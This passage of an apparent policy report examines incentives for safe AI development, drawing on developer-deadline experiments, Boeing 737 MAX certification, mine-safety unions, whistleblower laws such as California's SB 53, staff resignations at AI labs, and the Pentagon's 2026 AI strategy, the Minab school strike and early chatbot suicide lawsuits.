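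Participants received 8 points a round, minus penalties. Someone who reported a delay while the other developer appeared to be on time lost 4 points, which represented damage to their career. If one developer took a shortcut, each lost 2 points because poor software hurt the company's reputation. If both took shortcuts, each lost 3.

Suppose the other developer always reports delays honestly, and p is the chance that a deadline is unrealistic. The other developer will then appear to be on time with probability 1 − p, so reporting a delay is cheaper than taking a shortcut if

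4·(1 − p) < 2

Reporting a delay loses fewer points on average than taking a shortcut when p, the chance that the other developer will also be late, is above 50%. At 40%, a report loses an expected 2.4 points and a shortcut loses 2. At 90%, a report loses an expected 0.4 points. Austin therefore predicted that developers would stop taking shortcuts once unrealistic deadlines became common enough, because being late would no longer look like a personal failure.

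Basten and colleagues ran one experiment in which 48 students only chose between the options, and another in which 124 students did small programming tasks. The table shows how often students facing an unrealistic deadline chose to report the delay.

| Chance of an unrealistic deadline | Simple choices | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 43% |
| 50% | not tested | 55% |
| 60% | 58% | not tested |
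| 70% | not tested | 63% |
| 75% | 56% | not tested |
| 90% | 79% | 60% |

As unrealistic deadlines became more common, honest reports also became more common, but less sharply than Austin had predicted. The result for programming tasks is weaker, because the trend was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared pairs of students instead of counting every decision separately.

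The results do not support setting unrealistic deadlines. In the programming experiment, students took shortcuts in 26% of all rounds when such deadlines were least common and in 36% when they were most common. When unrealistic deadlines were most common, a larger share of the students who had them reported delays, but so many more students had them that the total number of shortcuts still rose.

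If job protection reduced the career penalty in the model from 4 points to 3, honest reporting would be the better choice for a developer even at a 40% chance of an unrealistic deadline, provided that the other developer reported honestly too. If the other developer always took shortcuts, the penalty would have to fall below 1.6 points. An engineer whose colleagues hide their shortcuts looks slow by comparison, so protection should work better when it covers the whole team.

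### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers appoint some of their own employees to check designs on its behalf. These employees often know the aircraft better than government officials, but the manufacturer controls their pay and careers. Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX, which it developed under pressure after Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient rival in 2010. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

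In an investigation published in 2020, the US House transportation committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did this work for the FAA. Among those who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Better job protection might have helped those employees, but it would not have corrected every mistake. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and the company kept the design anyway. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

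Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged his superiors in June 2018 to stop production because exhausted employees were making mistakes, but Boeing kept the factory running. Investigators did not trace either 737 MAX crash to the faults he described, so his warning is better evidence of how Boeing handled objections than of what caused the crashes.

In December 2020 Congress prohibited aircraft manufacturers from interfering with employees who do certification work for the FAA. Boeing then changed how it managed these employees. An expert panel that reviewed the new system in 2024 found that it had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation, because managers could still affect the employees' pay and their ranking for layoffs. An AI law that let a developer's own staff certify its models would face the same problem, even if it banned dismissal.

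### Unions that can close part of a mine

Many Boeing engineers belonged to a union, but membership did not give them the authority to stop an aircraft's certification. American coal miners have come closer to having such authority. Under an agreement between the United Mine Workers and a group of coal companies, union safety committees could inspect a mine, accompany government inspectors and, in extreme cases, close a dangerous section.

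In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) compared unionised and non-union underground mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for differences such as size, age and productivity. Unionised mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, and 29% to 83% fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because deaths were rare.

Unionised mines also reported about 35% more non-traumatic injuries. Employers can easily leave a sprained back out of the records, but a death or an amputation is much harder to hide. Morantz therefore thinks that union miners reported more of their minor injuries rather than suffering more of them. If protection has the same effect on AI engineers, a developer that protects its staff may record more incidents than a less safe rival. A regulator that judged the two by their self-reported incident counts would then penalise the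 safer developer.

Unions may not have caused the lower death rate. Union miners were older on average and may have been more experienced or better paid, and Morantz had no data on these differences for individual mines. The gap in traumatic injuries was also small until the late 1990s, so having a union was apparently not enough by itself. Morantz suggests the union may have become more effective as it learned how the safety regulator worked and expanded its own safety programmes. The benefit was clearest in large mines, perhaps because it was hard to run an active safety committee in small ones.

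These committees dealt with dangers to the miners themselves. An AI engineer who delays a release mostly protects strangers, and union members may be less willing to risk their pay for others' safety than for their own.

### What "protection" means in studies of robots

Research on industrial robots could also be read as evidence that job protection makes new technology safer. *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025) estimates that in European Union manufacturing from 2011 to 2019, a 10% increase in robots reduced injuries by 1.96% and deaths by 0.066%, but only in high-tech industries and in countries with strong worker protections.

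However, *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* (Social Europe, 2025) describes the least protected countries as those with low union membership, decentralised wage bargaining and little support for the unemployed. Protection here does not mean protection from dismissal for reporting a hazard. The article reports a safety benefit from robots in Finland, Denmark and Belgium, a weaker one in countries such as Germany and France, and no significant link between robots and safety in countries such as Poland and Greece.

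*Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, an article for the International Federation of Robotics, uses a different measure. It groups countries by the powers of their works councils, which employees elect to represent them. The benefit is stronger where employers need a council's agreement for some decisions, as in Germany and Austria, and disappears where they only have to consult it. This comparison is closer to an engineer's position because it separates being consulted from being able to block a decision. But it covers few countries, and they differ in many other ways. It also concerns how factories use robots, not when a company releases a product.

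### Laws that protect or pay whistleblowers

Most research on whistleblower laws concerns financial misconduct. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets American regulators pay people who report securities fraud a share of the resulting penalties. It applied to every public company at almost the same time, so researchers had no obvious comparison group. Some states, however, already rewarded whistleblowers for reporting fraud at companies in which state pension funds had invested. Berger and Lee used these companies as a comparison group, since Dodd-Frank gave them less reason to change.

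By this comparison, Dodd-Frank reduced the risk of fraud at large companies by 12% to 22%, according to Radical Compliance's *Whistleblower Awards Cut Fraud Risk*. Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work* explains that the estimate uses a score that predicts misstatements from a company's accounts, not a count of proven frauds. A company could improve its score by tidying its accounts without becoming more honest.

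In 2010, New York extended similar rewards to people who report corporate tax violations. *The Deterrence Effects of Tax Whistleblower Laws* reports that companies then avoided less state tax, and that the effect was larger in firms that granted employees fewer stock options. This fits the idea that employees with a stake in a company are less willing to report it. Whistleblower laws may therefore have less effect at AI companies that pay staff heavily in shares.

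The evidence for protecting whistleblowers from retaliation without also rewarding them is weaker. Cordis and Lambert (2017), in *Whistleblower laws and corporate fraud*, studied the 18 American states that then protected private employees who report wrongdoing. Where people were more aware of these laws, courts convicted fewer companies or their staff of fraud. The laws may have deterred fraud, but low conviction rates can also mean that prosecutors catch less of it.

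Financial fraud is easier to report than a dangerous AI model. A false entry in the accounts breaks a known rule and leaves a record, whereas an engineer who warns about a model is often predicting harm that may never happen. Such warnings are also difficult to reward, because fraud whistleblowers are paid a share of the money the government recovers, and there is no money to recover when a disaster doesn't happen.

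### Can job security protect careless work?

Employers object that an engineer who is hard to dismiss may become less careful. In 1984 Appleton and Baker compared 213 mines in Kentucky and Virginia and found more injuries, including serious ones, at unionised mines. They suggested that union miners might be less motivated, or that union rules for assigning jobs might be to blame. Their data covered a single year in one region, and other researchers criticised their methods. Morantz found the opposite for later years, even when she used a similar method, so the results may differ because unions did less for safety in the 1970s.

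Job security can reduce effort in other workplaces. Andrea Ichino and Regina Riphahn found in 2005 that new employees at a large Italian bank took more days off after probation, when they became hard to dismiss. This suggests that some people work less hard when they have less to fear, although absence is not the same as carelessness. Security can also make employees bolder. Viral Acharya and colleagues found in 2014 that innovation increased after American states adopted laws against unfair dismissal, perhaps because employees could try risky ideas without fearing for their jobs. In an AI company, that boldness could lead to better safety research or more dangerous models.

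A law against retaliation is narrower than general job security, because the employer may still dismiss someone for bad work. The reason for a dismissal is hard to prove, since an engineer who expects to be fired could file a safety report to gain protection, and a manager who wants to punish an honest report could blame poor performance.

False alarms also cost money, but many of them can be worth tolerating. In the testing-time example, a week's delay costs $5 million and an accident does $1 billion of harm, so letting engineers delay a release by a week is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 200 prevents an accident. If an accident would do only $100 million of harm, more than one alarm in 20 would have to prevent one.

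### Whistleblower rules for AI developers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly about safety plans and incident reports, but it also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that employees can sue over retaliation, whereas only the state's attorney general can enforce the law's other duties. Employees can also ask a court for an early order against the employer. If the order kept an engineer employed during the case, it would especially help someone whose visa depends on the job.

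The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a dangerous ability while trying to make a model faster may not qualify. The act also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. An engineer worried about a smaller accident would have to rely on other laws, which mostly protect people who report illegal conduct.

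SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter. But some outside evaluators now get only days or weeks to test a model, so directors could learn of a warning after the release. The act does not let the person who gave the warning delay the release.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover more people than SB 53, including contractors and former employees. It would protect warnings about substantial dangers to public safety even if the company had broken no law. It would also stop employers from using contracts to remove these rights, which addresses the confidentiality problem. Like SB 53, it would make objecting safer but leave the release decision with the company.

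### Staying or leaving

An engineer who cannot delay a release can still resign. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI might wipe out humanity and that both Anthropic and OpenAI were behaving irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed, although he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. He considered current models low-risk.

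David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI's reply is supported by its decision in September to delay GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. But one delay does not show how often managers overruled similar warnings.

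On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published an essay entitled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Following his advice might slow those companies, depending partly on who left. If people who make models more capable left, development would slow until the company replaced them. They might also join a competitor or start one. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety, and their company became one of OpenAI's main rivals. In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, an extra competitor increases the risk.

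If the people who test models leave, the company may lose the employees most likely to object. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Less than two weeks later it announced a new safety committee on its board. His departure may have weakened the company's internal safety work while increasing outside pressure on its leaders, and it is hard to tell which effect mattered more.

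An employee who resigns publicly can also tell regulators and customers things they could not otherwise learn, if the employee's contract allows it. But an employee can resign only once, whereas someone who stays can object to every release. Staying does little good if managers ignore the objections, and the employee's presence may then make the company look safer than it is.

The effect of losing testers also depends on whether the company has to finish its tests. Suppose 20 people need six weeks to test a model and half of them resign. If the company can release the model whenever it likes, it may run half the tests and keep its original release date. If a law requires every test, the remaining ten people will need about 12 weeks, so the company has a strong reason to persuade its testers to stay.

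## How military development differs from commercial development

An engineer at an AI company can resign over an unsafe release, but a soldier who distrusts a new weapon usually has to use it anyway. American soldiers also have fewer rights in court than a company's customers. However, the armed forces employ their own testers, can write safety requirements into contracts, and may lose a battle if a weapon fails. It is therefore unclear whether the military accepts more or less risk than a commercial developer.

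| Question | Commercial AI | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who buys it? | Millions of people and businesses | One government, which can set its own specifications |
| Who suffers the harm? | Users and bystanders | Soldiers, allies and civilians, often abroad |
| Who can sue? | Most victims, if they can prove their case | Few victims |
| Who sees failures? | Customers, journalists and rivals | Mainly the armed forces, which can keep them secret |
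| What does delay cost? | Sales, and benefits to users | Lives or a lost battle in wartime, often little in peacetime |

### Soldiers who cannot sue

In 1946 Congress allowed people to sue the federal government for negligence, except over combat in wartime. Four years later, in *Feres v. United States*, the Supreme Court added a much wider exception. Under the Feres doctrine, service members and their families cannot sue the government over injuries "incident" to military service.

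Courts can read those words very broadly. In April 2021 Cameron Beck, an Air Force sergeant, was riding his motorcycle home for lunch when a government employee, distracted by her phone, turned her van in front of him. He died at the scene. She pleaded guilty to criminal negligence, but the courts dismissed his widow's lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in *Beck v. United States* (2025).

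Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, finding none of the Court's reasons for the doctrine convincing. The Court had reasoned that soldiers have a special relationship with the federal government, that they already receive disability and death benefits, and that lawsuits could draw judges into military affairs and weaken discipline. Justice Sonia Sotomayor also called the doctrine difficult to justify but left any change to Congress, which agreed in 2019 to pay some victims of military medical malpractice.

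When its equipment injures a soldier, the government still pays benefits regardless of who was at fault, which works like a small amount of strict liability. But much of that money comes from a separate department, Veterans Affairs, so the officials who choose a weapon may hardly notice the cost. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to military hospital patients who could not sue, but that finding may not apply to weapons, because a doctor sees the patient, while a weapon's designer may never meet the people who use it.

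### When suppliers share the government's protection

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the coast of Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch would not open against the water pressure because it opened outwards. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

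The U.S. Supreme Court established the government-contractor defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). Under this defence, people cannot sue a supplier over the design of military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A federal trial court later applied this test in favour of Boeing, Bell and Eaton after an Osprey aircraft crash killed two service members, according to a ruling published by FindLaw.

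The justices reasoned that choosing a military design involves trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that juries should not second-guess the officials who make that choice. They added that suppliers would raise prices to cover expected damages, so the government would end up paying. The higher price might be useful because the government could learn from it which design is more dangerous, but it is less useful if the government has already studied the danger and accepted it.

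The duty to warn prevents suppliers from gaining by hiding what they know, but it gives them no reason to find out more. A supplier that never looks for a fault has nothing to disclose, and the defence can still protect it.

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court limited how far contractors can rely on this reasoning. In 2016, a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military services company, built a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan. The bomb killed five people and wounded 17, and an Army investigation mainly blamed Fluor's poor supervision. Six of the nine justices let an injured soldier continue his lawsuit because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about.

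The dissenting justices feared that such lawsuits would expose sensitive documents and make companies less willing to support combat operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). Congress could still override the decision. For now, plaintiffs can overcome this defence by showing that the company departed from what the government wanted, as Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* explains.

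The contractor defence may be weaker for commercial AI models. The justices in Boyle wrote that if an officer orders standard helicopters by model number, the government has shown no real interest in which way the hatches open, so the defence does not apply. Similarly, when the Pentagon installs a chatbot built for the public, officials may not have approved precise specifications for its behaviour. A developer that trained a model to the military's specifications would have a stronger defence. This is an inference from a case about helicopters, and courts may treat AI differently.

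Developers could also ask for indemnification, a promise by the government to cover their losses. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, allows this for unusually hazardous or nuclear risks that insurance does not cover. The Army used it in 1998 to protect the manufacturer of its anthrax vaccine. Indemnification is better for victims than immunity, because they can still sue and the government can afford to pay. But it weakens the developer's incentive to prevent harm as much as immunity does.

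### Why the military might take more risk, or less

An army at war may reasonably test a new weapon for less time than a company would test a new product. Suppose an air-defence system starts with a 10% chance of a friendly-fire accident that would kill 100 people, and testing reduces that chance as quickly as in the earlier testing-time example. If the system would save one person from enemy attacks every two weeks, 6.4 weeks of testing saves the most lives. If it would save two people a week, the army should test for less than one week.

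Getting that figure wrong in either direction leads to extra deaths. A commander who tests for under a week when the true figure is one death every two weeks causes about three extra deaths on average. One who tests for 6.4 weeks when the enemy is killing two people a week causes about five. Officials often have to guess the figure, because they do not know when the next attack will come or how well the system would stop it.

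Secrecy makes mistakes in military systems harder to correct. Customers complain publicly about a faulty product, but an army can classify a weapon's failures, so legislators and outside engineers may never learn of them. Immunity from lawsuits also removes the threat of damages and the chance that a lawsuit would make internal documents public.

There are also good reasons to expect more caution from military developers. A weapon that fails may kill the people who ordered it, so military buyers care more about reliability than a company's customers care about harm to strangers. Armed forces have traditionally tested major weapons for years. Commanders can lose their posts after an accident, and under the doctrine of command responsibility they can face prosecution if they fail to prevent war crimes they knew or should have known about.

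### Slow development and late feedback

Long development makes a weapon safer only if somebody finds its faults in time to fix them. Ding (2025), in *Machine Failing*, argues that the American military has often failed to do this with software. Its contractors typically follow a "waterfall" process, in which they agree all the requirements, then design the software, write it and test it. The soldiers and sailors who will use it mostly try it near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

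Three of his four cases are accidents that happened long after the military had signed a contract for the software.

| Accident | Contract | Year of accident | Deaths | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes shoots down an Iranian airliner | 1969 | 1988 | 290 | The display did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending |
| Patriot missile batteries target friendly aircraft in Iraq | 1985 | 2003 | 3 | The system had trouble telling friend from enemy |
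| USS John S. McCain hits an oil tanker | 2008 | 2017 | 10 | Touch-screen steering controls confused the crew |

In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued for adding a rate-of-climb display to the Aegis combat system that the Vincennes later carried. RCA left it out, so the crew had to compare altitude readings taken at different times to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. In 1988 they reported that a climbing airliner was descending towards them. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the software's requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

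The Patriot's problem had shown up in training exercises before the war. Three of the system's 12 engagements in the conflict involved friendly aircraft. On the McCain, crews regularly switched off the touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident. In a Navy survey after the collision, sailors overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

The fourth case went better. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which tests early versions with users and revises them often. The software began to fail because the evacuation needed far more flights than it could handle. Engineers fixed it within 12 hours with advice from the people using it. The Air Force planned 2,627 flights and helped move more than 120,000 people.

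Two older theories explain such accidents differently. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that are very complex and tightly coupled, meaning one failure quickly causes another. Supporters of high-reliability theory reply that some organisations, such as the crews of American nuclear aircraft carriers, avoid most accidents by learning from mistakes and letting experienced staff overrule procedures. Perrow's theory suggests doing without some systems, while high-reliability theory suggests better training and a stronger safety culture.

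Ding accepts that both theories explain part of what happened. One of the Patriot accidents may have begun when radars working close together produced a false missile track, which fits Perrow's theory. Exhausted and poorly trained sailors contributed to the McCain collision, as high-reliability theory would predict. But the military already knew about several of the faults, so the accidents were foreseeable, and better training could not have fixed a poor design. In an earlier case, from the 1991 Gulf War, engineers had written a correction for a timing error in the Patriot but did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect soldiers to leave the computer running for long periods. The system failed to stop a missile that killed 28 soldiers.

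These cases are good evidence that slow procurement can produce unsafe software, but they do not show how often it does, because the study does not count waterfall projects that never caused an accident. The successful case is a single 17-day operation in which a software failure would have disrupted flights rather than fired a missile. Ding himself doubts that constant revision would suit nuclear command systems.

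The cases also weaken the argument that command responsibility makes developers careful. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but held nobody responsible for the software. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. If commanders take the blame for a poor design, the people who chose it have little reason to improve the next one.

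### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon (now called the Department of War), ordered it to adopt AI much faster. His memo describes military AI as a race and says officials must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). They must also weigh risks as if the country were at war. In the air-defence example, they would always have to assume that delay would lead to many deaths.

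Hegseth wants the military to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Because the 30 days begin at release, the rule limits the time the military has for its own checks but does not directly punish a company that tests for longer beforehand. If a model needed 6.4 weeks of testing for a military task, officials would miss the deadline by about two weeks.

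He also set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law, and he listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Congress requires realistic testing of major weapons before full production, which the board cannot waive. But the military may adopt many AI tools without treating them as major weapons, and internal rules could then be the main protection.

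Hegseth argues that commercial AI improves so quickly that a model months old is already out of date, and that small teams will learn more from using new tools than from planning. In a January speech at SpaceX, he said the Pentagon would now treat obstacles such as testing and contracting rules as "operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A soldier may indeed die for lack of a useful tool, and the United States was at war with Iran seven weeks after he signed the memo.

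Part of the strategy follows Ding's advice. Hegseth wants developers to give soldiers tools early and collect their feedback within days. But Kessel Run's engineers could change their own software overnight, while an officer who finds a fault in a commercial model usually has to ask the developer to fix it. Early feedback also helps most before a system is in combat, and removing tests means more of the feedback comes from real operations.

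The strategy gives officials strong incentives to hurry. They must report every month on how quickly they deploy AI, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. The public part of the strategy requires no similar count of accidents or errors. Like the Chinese officials who once won promotion mainly through economic growth, these officials may neglect risks that nobody measures.

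Hegseth had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office from 94 to about 45 in May 2025, saying that this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. Congress created the office in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. With half the staff, it will find it harder to design realistic tests for models that change every few months, although more testers do not guarantee better tests. Government auditors found in 1988 that crews testing Aegis could often guess the direction and timing of a mock attack.

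### How safe is safe enough?

Critics had objected to this thinking before Hegseth signed his memo. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the supposed AI race with China has led the United States to abandon safety methods it developed during a real nuclear arms race. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought engineers in a democracy should measure a risk and leave the public and its representatives to decide whether to accept it.

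Before testing a system, safety engineers usually set a limit on how often it may fail. On one common scale, the most critical systems must fail less than once in every 10,000 times they are needed. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies instead offer general tests of a model's abilities, which reveal little about whether it can safely identify a target or plan an attack. They add that military and commercial models often share weaknesses, so an enemy can study the public version to find ways to attack the military one.

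The strictest limit, less than one failure in 10,000 uses, would be difficult to meet for a model that changes every month. Testers need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system meets it, and they may have to start again with each new model. The military could reserve that limit for weapons and accept a weaker one for office work. Because the same model can do both, Khlaaf and Myers West want officials to judge each use separately.

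Their doubt that AI had achieved any clear military success is now outdated, because one Army unit used the Maven targeting system to match, with 20 people, the performance of an earlier targeting team of more than 2,000. That result concerns speed and staffing, not how often Maven makes dangerous mistakes.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 put more emphasis on assurance, meaning evidence that a system works safely. National security agencies must still adopt AI quickly, but the systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum also calls for independent evaluation and a dedicated test range, and it makes commanders and agency leaders accountable. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former intelligence official, interprets the memorandum as requiring both speed and safety. Michael Horowitz, a former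 Pentagon official, sees more continuity with President Biden's policy than the White House admits, but doubts that the administration will carry out the memorandum.

The January strategy and the June memorandum are compatible in principle, since a military can move fast and still refuse to deploy a model that fails its tests. They conflict when a model is due for use before testing is finished. The outcome of such disputes between the testers and the people responsible for speed will show how much the June memorandum changed.

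### What cadets and the public prefer

Military training might make people better at spotting a machine's mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each participant had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could then change their answer.

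In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly responded to that information. If cadets use AI more sensibly because they know how well it has been tested, cutting the tests would remove some of the benefit of their training.

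The experiment is limited evidence about the effects of training. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, and the cadets may have differed from other students before they enrolled. The experiment also measured how people use advice, not how much safety they would give up for speed, and a cadet who rightly ignores a bad recommendation might still support sending an untested system to the front.

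Kahn and colleagues also interpret the Vincennes shootdown differently from Ding. They blame too little trust in the machine, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Ding writes that the system had accurate data but presented it badly. Both could be true, because people are more likely to reject correct information when it is hard to read.

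Members of the public prefer AI rules that put safety ahead of innovation, even in warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical rules for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. People chose rules that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than rules that favoured innovation, and this preference was about equally strong in all three settings. It was weakest in China, where the difference was not statistically significant. Wealthy, educated people in senior jobs, who probably resemble the officials making these decisions, favoured safety less strongly than others.

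The survey gave no estimate of how many soldiers might die while a safer system was being tested, and people might have answered differently if it had. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption that the public automatically accepts lower safety standards for military AI.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A commercial customer who dislikes a developer's usage rules can switch suppliers, but the Pentagon can also punish the developer. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its Claude model in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Nguyen and Horowitz treat these events as the background to the June memorandum, which orders agencies to end contracts with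 companies that repeatedly restrict the government's use of their AI.

The two sides disagree about who should set the limits. Amodei argued in February 2026 that AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, a safety claim that testing could support or refute. The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the law should determine how the military fights, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Starr's principle partly supports the Pentagon, since he did not want engineers deciding which risks a society accepts. But he expected democratic institutions to make that choice, and Congress has not yet set the limits in dispute, though Nguyen thinks it should.

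The dispute could make other developers less cautious, because a company that sees a rival lose government work over a safety limit has a reason not to impose one. The June memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling or substantially changing a system in use without the government's approval. That protects soldiers from losing a tool during a battle, but a developer who discovers a dangerous fault can only warn the military and wait for permission to act.

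### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Maven, a system supplied by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Many teams were working at once, so the average of about one target every 86 seconds does not show how long anyone spent checking each one. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

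The cause is still disputed. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

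These accounts imply different remedies. If the database listed the school as a military site, even a perfectly reliable model could have recommended it as a target, and the military needed more up-to-date intelligence. If officers ignored a warning, they needed more time or a stronger duty to check. If a model misread good data, more testing before deployment might have saved the children. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell which of these failures mattered most.

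Lawsuits are unlikely to reveal the answer. The families cannot use the 1946 law to sue the American government, because it excludes wartime combat and harm abroad. If they sued a supplier, it would argue that the military chose the target, a decision the Court's April ruling still protects. After an accident of this scale at a commercial company, victims' lawyers could probably demand the internal records. Here that work falls to Congress, journalists and the military's own investigators.

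### One model for two markets

Many developers now sell to both markets. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil website offers Pentagon staff a version of Google's Gemini, and Hegseth announced in January that it would add Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. A flaw in the underlying model could therefore affect both a hospital and an army, and most of the soldiers, unlike the hospital's patients, could not sue.

If a developer sells the same model to the military and to commercial customers, the commercial customers' right to sue also protects soldiers. Suppose the military accounts for a fifth of the $1 billion of harm in the testing-time example, and the developer expects to pay for everything except that fifth. It would test for about 5.5 weeks instead of 6.4, and soldiers would benefit from nearly all the testing it did for its other customers. If it built a separate military version and expected to pay for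 none of the harm, liability would give it no reason to test that version, so the Pentagon would have to require the tests.

Military practice can also influence commercial products. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that civilian engineers sometimes borrow military safety standards, so a weaker standard for weapons could spread to hospitals or power stations. Stricter standards could spread too. If the Pentagon required independent tests before it bought a model, the developer would already have paid for them and could offer the safer model to everyone at little extra cost.

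Secrecy limits how much information about faults passes between the commercial and military markets. A company that finds a fault through its commercial customers can tell the Pentagon, and the contractor defence gives it a legal reason to do so. But if soldiers discover a fault during a classified operation, a hospital using the same model may never be told. The military could describe the fault without revealing the operation, much as governments already warn companies about some of the software flaws their intelligence agencies find.

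## How AI companies have responded to law, lawsuits and oversight

Families of chatbot users have begun to sue AI developers, whereas soldiers and their families can rarely sue a supplier. Since late 2024, AI developers have also faced new safety laws, government demands for early access to models and investigations of a serious security breach. Several of these pressures arrived within weeks of one another, so judging which ones could have influenced a company's decision requires comparing dates. For example, a lawsuit filed in November cannot have caused a delay announced in September, although fear of being sued might have.

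### Lawsuits over suicides

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The judge let most of her claims go ahead and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The terms are secret, and no court decided whether the chatbot was defective.

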